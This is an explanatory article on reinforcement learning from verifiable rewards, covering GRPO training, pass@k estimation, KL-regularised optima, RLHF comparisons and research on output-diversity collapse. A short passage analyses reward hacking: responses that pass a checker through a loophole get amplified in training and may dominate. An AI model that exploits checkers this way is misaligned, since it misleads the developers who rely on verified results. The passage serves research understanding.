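# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards after pretraining: why it may narrow a model's output distribution

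## How reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks whose results a program can check. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the right ones become more likely. Developers apply RLVR after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Kyars's 2026 reference book *What is RLVR?* lists mathematics, code, proofs, tools and agent environments as sources of checkable rewards. The method has raised accuracy a great deal, but researchers disagree about where the gains come from. RLVR may teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may mostly make the model give correct answers more often on problems it could already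 solve occasionally.

### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining doesn't label text as correct or incorrect, so the model learns common mistakes along with sound arguments.

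To write a response, the software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its T tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)

A next-token predictor thus defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, called the model's output distribution. Any particular long response is improbable. For example, a response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 1 in 23,000. The useful quantity is the success probability p for a given problem, which is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that would pass the check. A model can have p = 0.8 even if every individual response is unlikely.

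### One training step

R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a fairly pure example of the loop because its developers applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the settings. In each step, the current model writes 16 complete responses, or rollouts, to each of 32 questions, and a verifier scores all 512. For mathematics, the verifier compares the final answer, which the model must put in a specified format, with the known answer. For competition programming, it compiles the code and runs it against test cases. A correct response receives an accuracy reward of 1 and an incorrect one receives 0, regardless of the reasoning that led to the answer. R1-Zero also received a separate reward for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags.

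The algorithm next turns rewards into advantages, numbers that determine whether a response becomes more or less probable and how strongly. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response only with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, and each incorrect rollout gets about −0.26. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to this part of the update. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt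 than older methods because each rollout's advantage depends on the others in its group.

The last step is to update the model. For each response, the algorithm computes the ratio of the response's probability under the model being updated to its probability under the model that generated it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. The update aims to increase this product, which means raising the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowering the probability of those with negative advantages. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move the ratio too far in one update, and many versions add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. When the only reward comes at the end of a response, every token in the response has the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive one.

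Then the updated model writes new rollouts and the cycle starts again. R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps. Its average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The dispute starts from the fact that the model saw only solutions it had written itself during this loop.

GRPO and the name RLVR both slightly predate R1. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes it as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that uses fewer training resources. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which applied PPO to a model that had already been through supervised and preference training, using roughly 30,000 prompts and a reward of 10 for a verified answer and 0 otherwise.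 The gains were modest, with the smaller model going from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RLVR to both works, which slightly overstates DeepSeekMath's role, because its main runs scored responses with a learned reward model, itself trained on rule-based judgements. DeepSeek-R1 combined GRPO with rule-based checks at scale.

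### Measuring what a model can solve

Single-attempt accuracy can't distinguish a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it once in fifty tries. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses passes. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) give three example programming tasks on which their model Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With a hundred attempts, the formula makes success practically certain on the second task and gives a 39% chance on the third. Across the full set of 164 tasks, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per task, and a version with further fine-tuning solved 77.5% with a hundred.

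In practice nobody knows p. The obvious remedy is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones and put c/n into the formula, but the result is biased. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards, so random errors in the estimate of p pull the average result below the true value. Chen and colleagues use this estimator instead, with n at least as large as k:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the share of k-sample subsets that contain no correct response. If one of 200 samples is correct, exactly half of the 100-sample subsets contain it, so the estimate of pass@100 is 50%, whereas the naive formula gives 39%.

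Coverage is the share of a set of problems that a model solves at least once in a stated number of attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found that Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that expected coverage is pass@k averaged over the problems, but avoids the word "coverage" because it suggests that each problem is either solved or not. That concern is fair, because the third Codex task would count as solved in about two out of five evaluations with a hundred attempts each, and as unsolved in the rest, with no change in the model.

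### Why "impossible" needs a sampling budget

A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a softmax, a function that takes the exponential of each token's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Because exponentials are never zero, every token has a nonzero probability at every position. Every finite string therefore has a nonzero probability too, including a correct proof of any theorem whose proof is short enough for the model to write out. Brown and colleagues conclude that such a model reaches perfect coverage given unlimited samples.

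Saying that a base model (the model before the RLVR in question) *cannot* produce a solution is therefore meaningful only if one states how many attempts it gets. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove that on-policy training, which learns only from the current model's own samples, never finds a response whose starting probability is exactly zero. They acknowledge that softmax models have practically no such responses. In practice they use "empirical support", or more plainly "reachable outputs", to mean the correct outputs probable enough to appear in a finite number of samples. The probability threshold follows from pass@k. If k independent attempts all fail, then with 95% confidence the probability p of success on each attempt is at most about 3/k. This bound is 0.037%, or one in 2,700, for 8,192 attempts and 1.2% for 256. For a group of 16 rollouts it is nearly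 19%, so 16 failures rule out very little.

The number of attempts per question can also differ greatly between training and evaluation. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which amounted to 1.6 passes over its questions and an average of about 26 rollouts per question. A solution with a probability of one in 2,700 per attempt would probably appear in an evaluation with 8,192 attempts, but would have about a 1% chance of appearing in 26 rollouts, unless training on other questions had raised its probability.

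A measured pass@k depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. A higher temperature spreads the draws more evenly across likely and unlikely tokens, and Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. Wu and colleagues sample at 0.6 and discard the least likely tokens at each position, a common method called top-p sampling. This means some strings that the model gives positive probability can never appear.

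### Three meanings of "narrower"

When researchers write that RLVR narrows a model, they may mean that its entropy falls. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes. It equals −Σ q log q, where q is the probability of each outcome, and is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The outcomes may be next tokens or final answers, and the two entropies can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B, an RLVR-trained model, with its starting point, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs). Averaged over five maths benchmarks, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, meaning the trained model was less certain of each next token, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, meaning its final answers varied less.

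Lower entropy by itself may be harmless. A model might get a problem right 20% of the time, half of those times by algebra and half by geometry, with the other 80% of its responses scattered over forty wrong answers. If training removed the wrong answers and kept the correct responses in their old proportions, answer entropy would drop to zero, but the model would solve the problem every time and still use each method half the time. Wu and colleagues derive this outcome as the ideal limit of RLVR without a KL penalty.

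Pass@k, the usual metric, can miss a loss of methods. Suppose the trained model always solves that problem by algebra and never by geometry. Its pass@k has gone up for every k, even though it no longer uses one of the two methods. *EliteReplay* (2026) proposes U@k, the expected number of distinct strategies among the correct responses in a random subset of k samples. For large k, this would fall from two to one. Counting strategies takes more judgement than counting answers. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) separates differences of wording from differences of approach by clustering up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems, selected because they admit several approaches, which many problems don't. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) adds that even before RLVR, correctness and the diversity of correct solutions vary separately from one benchmark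 level to the next, so a low count of methods after training means little without the count before it.

The most serious kind of narrowing is a fall in coverage, where the trained model solves fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts at each one. Coverage can fall without a drop in entropy, because a model could stop producing the correct answer to a problem while its wrong answers became more varied.

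### Two problems, two models

A small example shows how accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. A base model solves problems A and B 2% of the time each. After RLVR the model solves A 80% of the time and B never. Averaged over the two problems:

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

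The trained model is twenty times better for a user who wants one answer. With 35 attempts and a reliable checker, the base model is already slightly ahead, and with 256 it solves nearly everything while the trained model still solves only half. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) illustrate their main finding with a pair of problems of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

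An evaluator could not confirm from a finite number of attempts that the trained model never solves B, as the example supposes. After 256 failures, the evaluator knows only that p is probably below 1.2%. If p were 0.1%, the model would fail all 256 attempts about three times in four, yet would almost certainly succeed at least once in 8,192. Training would then have made correct answers to B much rarer without eliminating them, and anyone relying on repeated sampling would need many more attempts to find one.

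The example also doesn't explain why the model improved on A but not on B. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that RLVR helps when the answer a model samples most often is correct, and does harm when the correct answer is present but rare. By that rule, both problems seem to be at risk, since only 2% of the responses to each are correct. For each problem, a group of 16 rollouts has only a 28% chance of containing at least one correct response, so the difference could be due to luck.

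Averages can hide gains as well as losses. If we add a problem C, which the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts and the trained model solves 30% of the time, average pass@256 over the three problems is about 67% for both models, even though the trained model no longer solves B and now solves C. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes the same pattern in real runs. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable while others were no longer solved, and the total could still decline. A falling coverage curve therefore doesn't rule out newly solvable problems, and finding them requires tracking problems individually.

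### The claim in two strengths

The strong form of the claim examined here is that RLVR produces nothing new. Yue and colleagues come close to this when they conclude that the reasoning paths of current RLVR models already exist in the base model's output distribution, and that the base model bounds what the trained model can do. They acknowledge the softmax problem, noting that even random typing would succeed given an astronomically large number of attempts, k. They base their claim on budgets of roughly 128 or 1,024 attempts. Within such limits, they claim that the base model can also solve whatever the trained model solves in a realistic number of attempts, though it may need a larger, still realistic number.

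In the weak form of the claim, most of the gain comes from reweighting, which means that training makes correct responses the model could already reach more probable and only occasionally adds new ones. Wu and colleagues reach this conclusion after finding that training added a few new solutions but lost a larger number. *DeepSeekMath* contains an early version of the claim, since its reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority votes among samples but did not change pass@k.

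"Reweighting", like "impossible", must be used carefully. Any two softmax models with the same vocabulary give positive probability to the same strings, so each is trivially a reweighting of the other, and even a randomly initialised model could be "reweighted" into one that solves hard mathematical problems. The weak claim is therefore informative only if the correct responses were reachable before training within a stated budget. The strong and weak forms also need different evidence. One well-checked problem that was far outside the base model's reach and is reliably solved after training would refute the strong form. It would not refute the weak form, which concerns proportions. Testing the weak form requires counting how many solutions training made more frequent, how many it added and how many it lost.

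## What the reward asks for: checked answers compared with human preferences

When a model solves fewer problems after RLVR than before, the cause may be the training objective, in which case even a perfect algorithm would produce the decline. Or the objective may be harmless, and real algorithms may miss its optimum. A short calculation can distinguish these cases, because the optimum of the usual objective can be found exactly. The same calculation applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method in which the reward is a score learned from people's judgements. In RLHF, the optimal output distribution can itself be very narrow.

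### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability that a reference model gives to response y, and let r(y) be the reward. In RLVR the reference is usually the base model. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from the trained model π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the trained model gives more probability to responses that the reference model rarely produces. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

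To find the maximum, put both terms under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, but dividing them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), where the first term is constant. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so J reaches its maximum only at π = π*. The best possible result of training is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

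Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training then approximates the posterior by adjusting the model's parameters, which statisticians call variational inference. This interpretation helps distinguish choosing a bad target distribution from failing to reach a good one.

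### Correct answers keep their relative odds

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Every correct response then gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every incorrect one gets a factor of 1. After rescaling, a problem with success probability p in the reference model has a new success probability of

p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵ ≈ 148, and p* = 7.42 / (7.42 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89. Each correct response becomes about 18 times as probable, however common or rare it was. If the base model solved the problem by algebra 3.75% of the time and by geometry 1.25% of the time, the optimum gives about 66% algebra and 22% geometry, the same three-to-one ratio.

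Harder problems need a smaller β. If the base model solves a problem once in 2,700 attempts, the optimum solves it only 5% of the time at β = 0.2, but 89% of the time at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, p* approaches 1 for every problem with p above zero, and the optimum becomes the base model conditioned on being correct, so incorrect responses disappear and correct ones keep their relative probabilities. With the checker, anyone can sample from this distribution without training by drawing responses from the base model until one passes, which takes 20 attempts on average when p = 0.05. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target distribution drops every reply that contains a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of the others.

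Because p* is larger than p whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, an exact optimum never lowers pass@k on a training problem, for any k. Observed losses must therefore have another cause. On training problems, the main candidate is that real algorithms use only a few samples at a time. Problems also share the model's parameters, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. The objective has no term for problems outside the training set, so it doesn't penalize losses on them.

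GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* but reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. When two correct responses earn equal rewards, the ratio between their probabilities is the same in the optimum as in the reference model, whatever β is, so a rare correct solution stays rarer than a common one by the same factor. This remains true if developers use the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions. The argument is sound, but it describes a failure to even out the base model's preferences. In the example above, geometry rises from about 1% to 22% but stays three times rarer than algebra.

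GX-Chen and colleagues found a stronger effect in an experiment than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep the odds they had in the base model. But across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with this reward ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured, so a few presumably settled on 2. If so, at least part of the collapse came from the training process, because no value of β makes 2 alone the optimum. Changing the optimum still helped, as many runs learned a nearly even mix when correct answers earned a bonus that grew with their rarity in the reference model.

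### Without the penalty, any correct output will do

Setting β to zero differs from letting it approach zero. At zero there is no penalty, so every distribution that puts all its probability on correct responses earns an average reward of 1. This includes both the conditioned base model and a model that always outputs one memorised solution. Korbak and colleagues stress that neither better exploration nor a better reward would remove this problem, because the objective does not reward preserving the rest of the distribution. If one response scores even slightly higher than all others, the optimal model produces only that response.

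*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to expected reward itself, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the optimum gives outcomes probabilities proportional to their rewards. When all correct responses earn the same reward, "pressure" seems too strong a word, because every mixture of them has the same expected reward. The starting point and the training algorithm then determine which mixture the model learns.

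This matters in practice because many developers leave the penalty out. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models with open weights and training data. Its RLVR stage uses a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. Averaged over 15 tasks, that stage changed the diversity of final answers by only about five percentage points in either direction, a milder effect than the theory allows. A finite training run that starts from a varied model can stop long before it reaches a degenerate optimum.

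### Human preferences give graded scores

RLHF uses much the same loop as RLVR with a different scorer. The standard procedure, which Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, followed, begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only the difference between the two scores matters:

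P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Finally, an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to raise its score, with a KL penalty that keeps it near the supervised model. Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Because preference scores are graded, the optimum no longer multiplies the probabilities of all acceptable responses by the same factor. A score difference of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies that response's relative odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model used two styles equally often, and 27% of comparisons favoured the second, the optimal model would use the second style about once in 22,000 responses. Its odds would match the annotators' only at β = 1. Modest majorities are common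 in such data. Korbak and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two influential RLHF projects.

Smaller values of β make the effect extreme. Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05, which turns the same difference into a factor of nearly 500 million. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a difference of 0.1 makes the better-scoring response more than 10⁴³ times as likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum is unique and gives every output a nonzero probability, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but no feasible amount of sampling would produce a response with a probability of one in 10⁴³.

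The strength of the penalty, β, also determines whether the optimum favours a common response with a decent reward or a rare one with a higher reward. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the rewards are 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model produces the lower-reward response about 6.7 times as often. The optimum favours the common response when β is above about 0.13 and the rare one when β is below that. RLHF can therefore promote responses that the reference model seldom produced, which RLVR cannot do among correct answers that all receive the same reward.

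RLVR preserves the odds between correct answers because they all receive the same reward, whether or not a program computes it. If developers add partial credit for passing some of the tests, or a bonus for short solutions, the rewards for correct answers differ again, and the exponential changes the odds between them as it does in RLHF.

### Where the two methods differ

| | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
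| Source of reward | A model trained on human comparisons | A program, such as an answer checker or unit test |
| Form of reward | Graded score | Usually 1 or 0 |
| Typical tasks | Conversation, summaries, creative writing | Mathematics, code, instructions with checkable constraints |
| Typical error | Overoptimisation: the score keeps rising while real quality falls | Loopholes: the checker accepts bad work or rejects good work |
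| KL penalty | Part of the standard recipe | Optional, and often weak or absent |
| What may narrow | Style, tone and opinion | Solution methods and the range of problems solved |

If a reward model overrates a response by 0.5, that error multiplies the response's odds at the optimum by 148 when β = 0.1, even against responses that are just as good. Such errors are often systematic. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' excessive preference for long or list-formatted answers to patterns in their training data, and argues that standard RLHF magnifies these patterns. A KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the model close to the kinds of responses that people compared to train the reward model.

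With a binary checker, the optimum scales up wrong responses that pass by the same factor as right ones. Suppose that 4.5% of the base model's responses to a problem are sound and another 0.5% pass through a loophole. At β = 0.2, the exact optimum contains about 80% sound responses and 9% loophole responses. Loophole responses are about 18 times as common as before, but they still make up a tenth of the passing responses. Real training need not keep that ratio, particularly without a penalty, and an exploit has an advantage if it starts out more common than sound responses. A checker can also narrow a model by rejecting valid answers written in an unusual form, which the optimum then treats as errors.

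### Measuring diversity after RLHF

In an early controlled study, Kirk and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons. They then drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts from the supervised model and another 16 from the RLHF model. Summaries of the same post varied much less in word sequences and meaning after RLHF, but the measure of logical consistency showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests a common style.

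They also used the reward model without reinforcement learning, by drawing 16 summaries from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest score. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied as the supervised model's by the first two measures, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the common style. A stronger KL penalty should pull the model back towards the more varied supervised model, but in their tests it lowered both quality and the variety of summaries for each post. The trained model can therefore differ from the exact optimum in RLHF too. For general instruction following, initial experiments showed no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

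Later work looked for a cause in the comparisons themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators favour familiar text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward as the true quality plus α times the log-probability of the response under a pretrained model. Inserting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

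Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, which shifts probability among equally good responses towards those that were already more likely. If α/β were 5, for example, odds of 2 to 1 between two equally good jokes would become 64 to 1.

The test for this bias used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The more probable response tended to have the higher helpfulness rating, and the fitted α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two pretrained models supplied the probabilities. This is good evidence that a bias exists, but weaker evidence of how much sharpening follows, because the fit used log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens at β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 per token would raise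 the exponent to about 1.06, whereas putting 0.57 directly into the formula gives 6.7. The more probable response may also have been better in ways the correctness rating didn't capture, such as clarity.

Replacing human annotators with models may not remove the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that language models used as judges also prefer text they can easily predict.

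The narrowing isn't always permanent. When *Verbalized Sampling* prompted for several responses with their probabilities instead of one response, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, recovering about 67% of the base model's diversity. Models could still produce much of the variety, but seldom did when simply asked for one joke. Measures of wording and average meaning may also miss some of the narrowing. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening even after training designed to preserve diversity. Such narrowing is a particular concern for researchers who want to use language models in place of human survey respondents, the use examined in the Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*.

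### Which training stage removes diversity

Researchers have disagreed about whether preference training causes most of the loss of diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, drew answers that all had essentially the same meaning. But *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that supervised fine-tuning often causes diversity to collapse too, and that the loss is worse in larger models. An earlier forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, had argued that there was no strong reason to expect RLHF to narrow outputs more than other fine-tuning does, though its evidence came from a limited set of models.

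Karouzos and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They tracked three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all built from the same pretrained model. Think was first fine-tuned on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models. Instruct started from that fine-tuned model and trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses, removed any reasoning before the final answer, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

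| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because supervised fine-tuning had already left Think with little. The effect of a training method thus depended heavily on the data and on earlier training stages. RLVR had the smallest average effect, but as the last stage of Instruct's training, it removed diversity equal to 37% of the pretrained model's on GSM8K's word problems.

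The 93% for RL-Zero is also less impressive than it looks, because some of the variety it kept probably consists of different mistakes. Its variants answered only 49% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, while Think answered 93%. In creative writing, which its reward didn't cover, RL-Zero kept about 100% of the diversity, but a model judge preferred its stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct won more than 97% of these comparisons, but their effective number of distinct stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

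Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs only, to separate useful from harmful narrowing. On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the fall in diversity remained. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, 38% remained, and the rest came from removing wrong answers. Their measure covers final answers, so it could miss a loss of reasoning methods that lead to the same result.

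Deployed models usually receive both kinds of training, as Think and Instruct did, and Tulu 3 before them. When developers apply RLVR after preference training and include a KL penalty, the reference is usually the preference-tuned model. The optimum then keeps that model's relative probabilities of correct answers, including any narrowing that the earlier stages caused. Because those stages may also have made a finished chatbot's style uniform, that uniformity is weak evidence about RLVR unless someone has measured the model immediately before RLVR.

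### Different verifiers change what stays reachable

Two perfectly accurate verifiers can still push a model in different directions, because each accepts a different set of responses. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) compared two verifiers on Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One checked only the final answers to 7,500 maths problems. The other required responses to meet every explicit constraint in an instruction, such as a length limit or a required keyword. After training a model with one verifier, they sampled 32 responses per prompt from it on the other verifier's task.

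Maths training made a single response more likely to follow instructions, on average, but reduced the number of prompts that the model could satisfy at all. On IFEval, the success rate of Qwen3-8B-Base rose by 6.5 percentage points for a single attempt, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. Both models showed this pattern on both instruction-following benchmarks, and the share fell by between 3.7 and 11.4 points. On prompts that a model had sometimes satisfied, it moved towards always succeeding or always failing. These losses don't conflict with the result for exact optima, because the maths verifier never scored responses to these prompts.

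Training on instructions had a different effect on mathematics. The models increasingly began with an answer instead of a derivation, and the share of competition problems solved fell for every number of attempts from 4 to 32. Instruction training also affected later maths training. When Wei and colleagues then trained the model on maths, the share of problems with both correct and incorrect rollouts fell from 33.6% to 1.6% in twenty steps. By then the model solved 47.7% of the problems in every rollout. It solved 50.8% in none, but with so few mixed groups, GRPO had almost no signal left to improve on them.

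When instruction training followed maths training, the models lost much of their gain in mathematics. A KL penalty for diverging from the maths-trained model preserved more of this gain, but the strongest setting, β = 0.12, which largely retained maths performance, also gave the smallest improvement in following instructions. Training on either task alone gave only small gains when responses had to satisfy both verifiers. On MathIF, a benchmark of maths problems with added constraints, Qwen3-8B-Base gave a correct answer that obeyed the constraints in 9.4% of attempts. Maths training raised this to 11.8% and instruction training to 14.8%. Wei and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so the exact sizes of these effects could change with another random seed.

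Wei and colleagues also tested whether instruction training had erased the ability to solve the maths problems. The instruction-trained and base models differed most at the first token of a response. On competition problems, the instruction-trained models' most likely first token was "Answer", to which the two base models had given average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. When Wei and colleagues forced the instruction-trained models to begin with a step-by-step opening, without changing their parameters, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose for both. At least some of the missing solutions were therefore still in the models' output distributions, but they followed an opening that the models had almost stopped producing.

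## How pretraining makes the reward signal usable

The optimum in the previous section exists even for a model with random weights, but RLVR can approach it only if some rollouts are correct. Pretraining determines how often they are.

### Random weights almost never earn a reward

Suppose an untrained model gives each of the 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary about the same probability, and the checker ignores the reasoning and requires only that the response end with five specific tokens, which spell out the answer in the right format. The probability of producing those five tokens is about 1 in 10²⁵, whatever comes before them. A computer cluster that produced a billion rollouts per second would take about 300 million years, on average, to produce its first success. A one-token answer would be easier to produce by chance, but a working program or a proof needs far more than five correct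 tokens.

Pretraining greatly raises the odds that a sampled response is correct. R1-Zero's starting model, for example, already solved 15.6% of AIME problems on the first attempt. This matters because RLVR algorithms sample only a few rollouts per problem at a time. If each rollout is correct with probability p = 0.0001, a group of 8 has a 0.08% chance of containing at least one correct response, or about one group in 1,250. With p = 0.1, the chance is 57%.

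### Groups with identical rewards

When all the rollouts in a group fail, or all pass, GRPO gives each rollout an advantage of zero, which multiplies its gradient by zero however good or bad the reasoning was. The reward for that problem therefore has no effect, though a KL penalty and updates from other problems can still change the model.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each rollout is correct with probability p, all N rollouts in a group get the same result with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) notes that mixed groups are most likely at p = 0.5, where 99% of groups of 8 contain both correct and incorrect responses. At p = 0.9, only 57% do. Balanced groups also allow more comparisons. A group of 8 with one correct response contains 7 pairs of a correct and an incorrect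 response, while a group with four correct responses contains 16.

If the algorithm only subtracts a mean, the average gradient is still correct, because the rare mixed groups make up for the empty ones in the long run. But with p = 0.0001, a single group out of 1,250 supplies the whole gradient, so the update depends heavily on what the one correct response in that group happened to contain.

On many problems, even capable models rarely succeed. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each of 1,000 questions from a common training set, using two models specialised in mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved 34% of the questions, and the 7-billion-parameter model never solved 25.8%. In September 2025 they added a notice that the preprint contains an issue under investigation, but these figures are simple counts and probably more reliable than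 the rest of the paper. Fifty failures on a question show only that p, the chance that a response is correct, is probably below 6%.

Their remedy is to generate 4 to 8 responses first and complete the group only if these include both successes and failures. This saves computation on questions that are too easy or too hard, but it also delays learning on questions the model rarely solves. If the model solves a question with probability p = 0.01, the question has an 8% chance of passing a screen of 8 responses, whereas a full group of 32 would contain a success 28% of the time.

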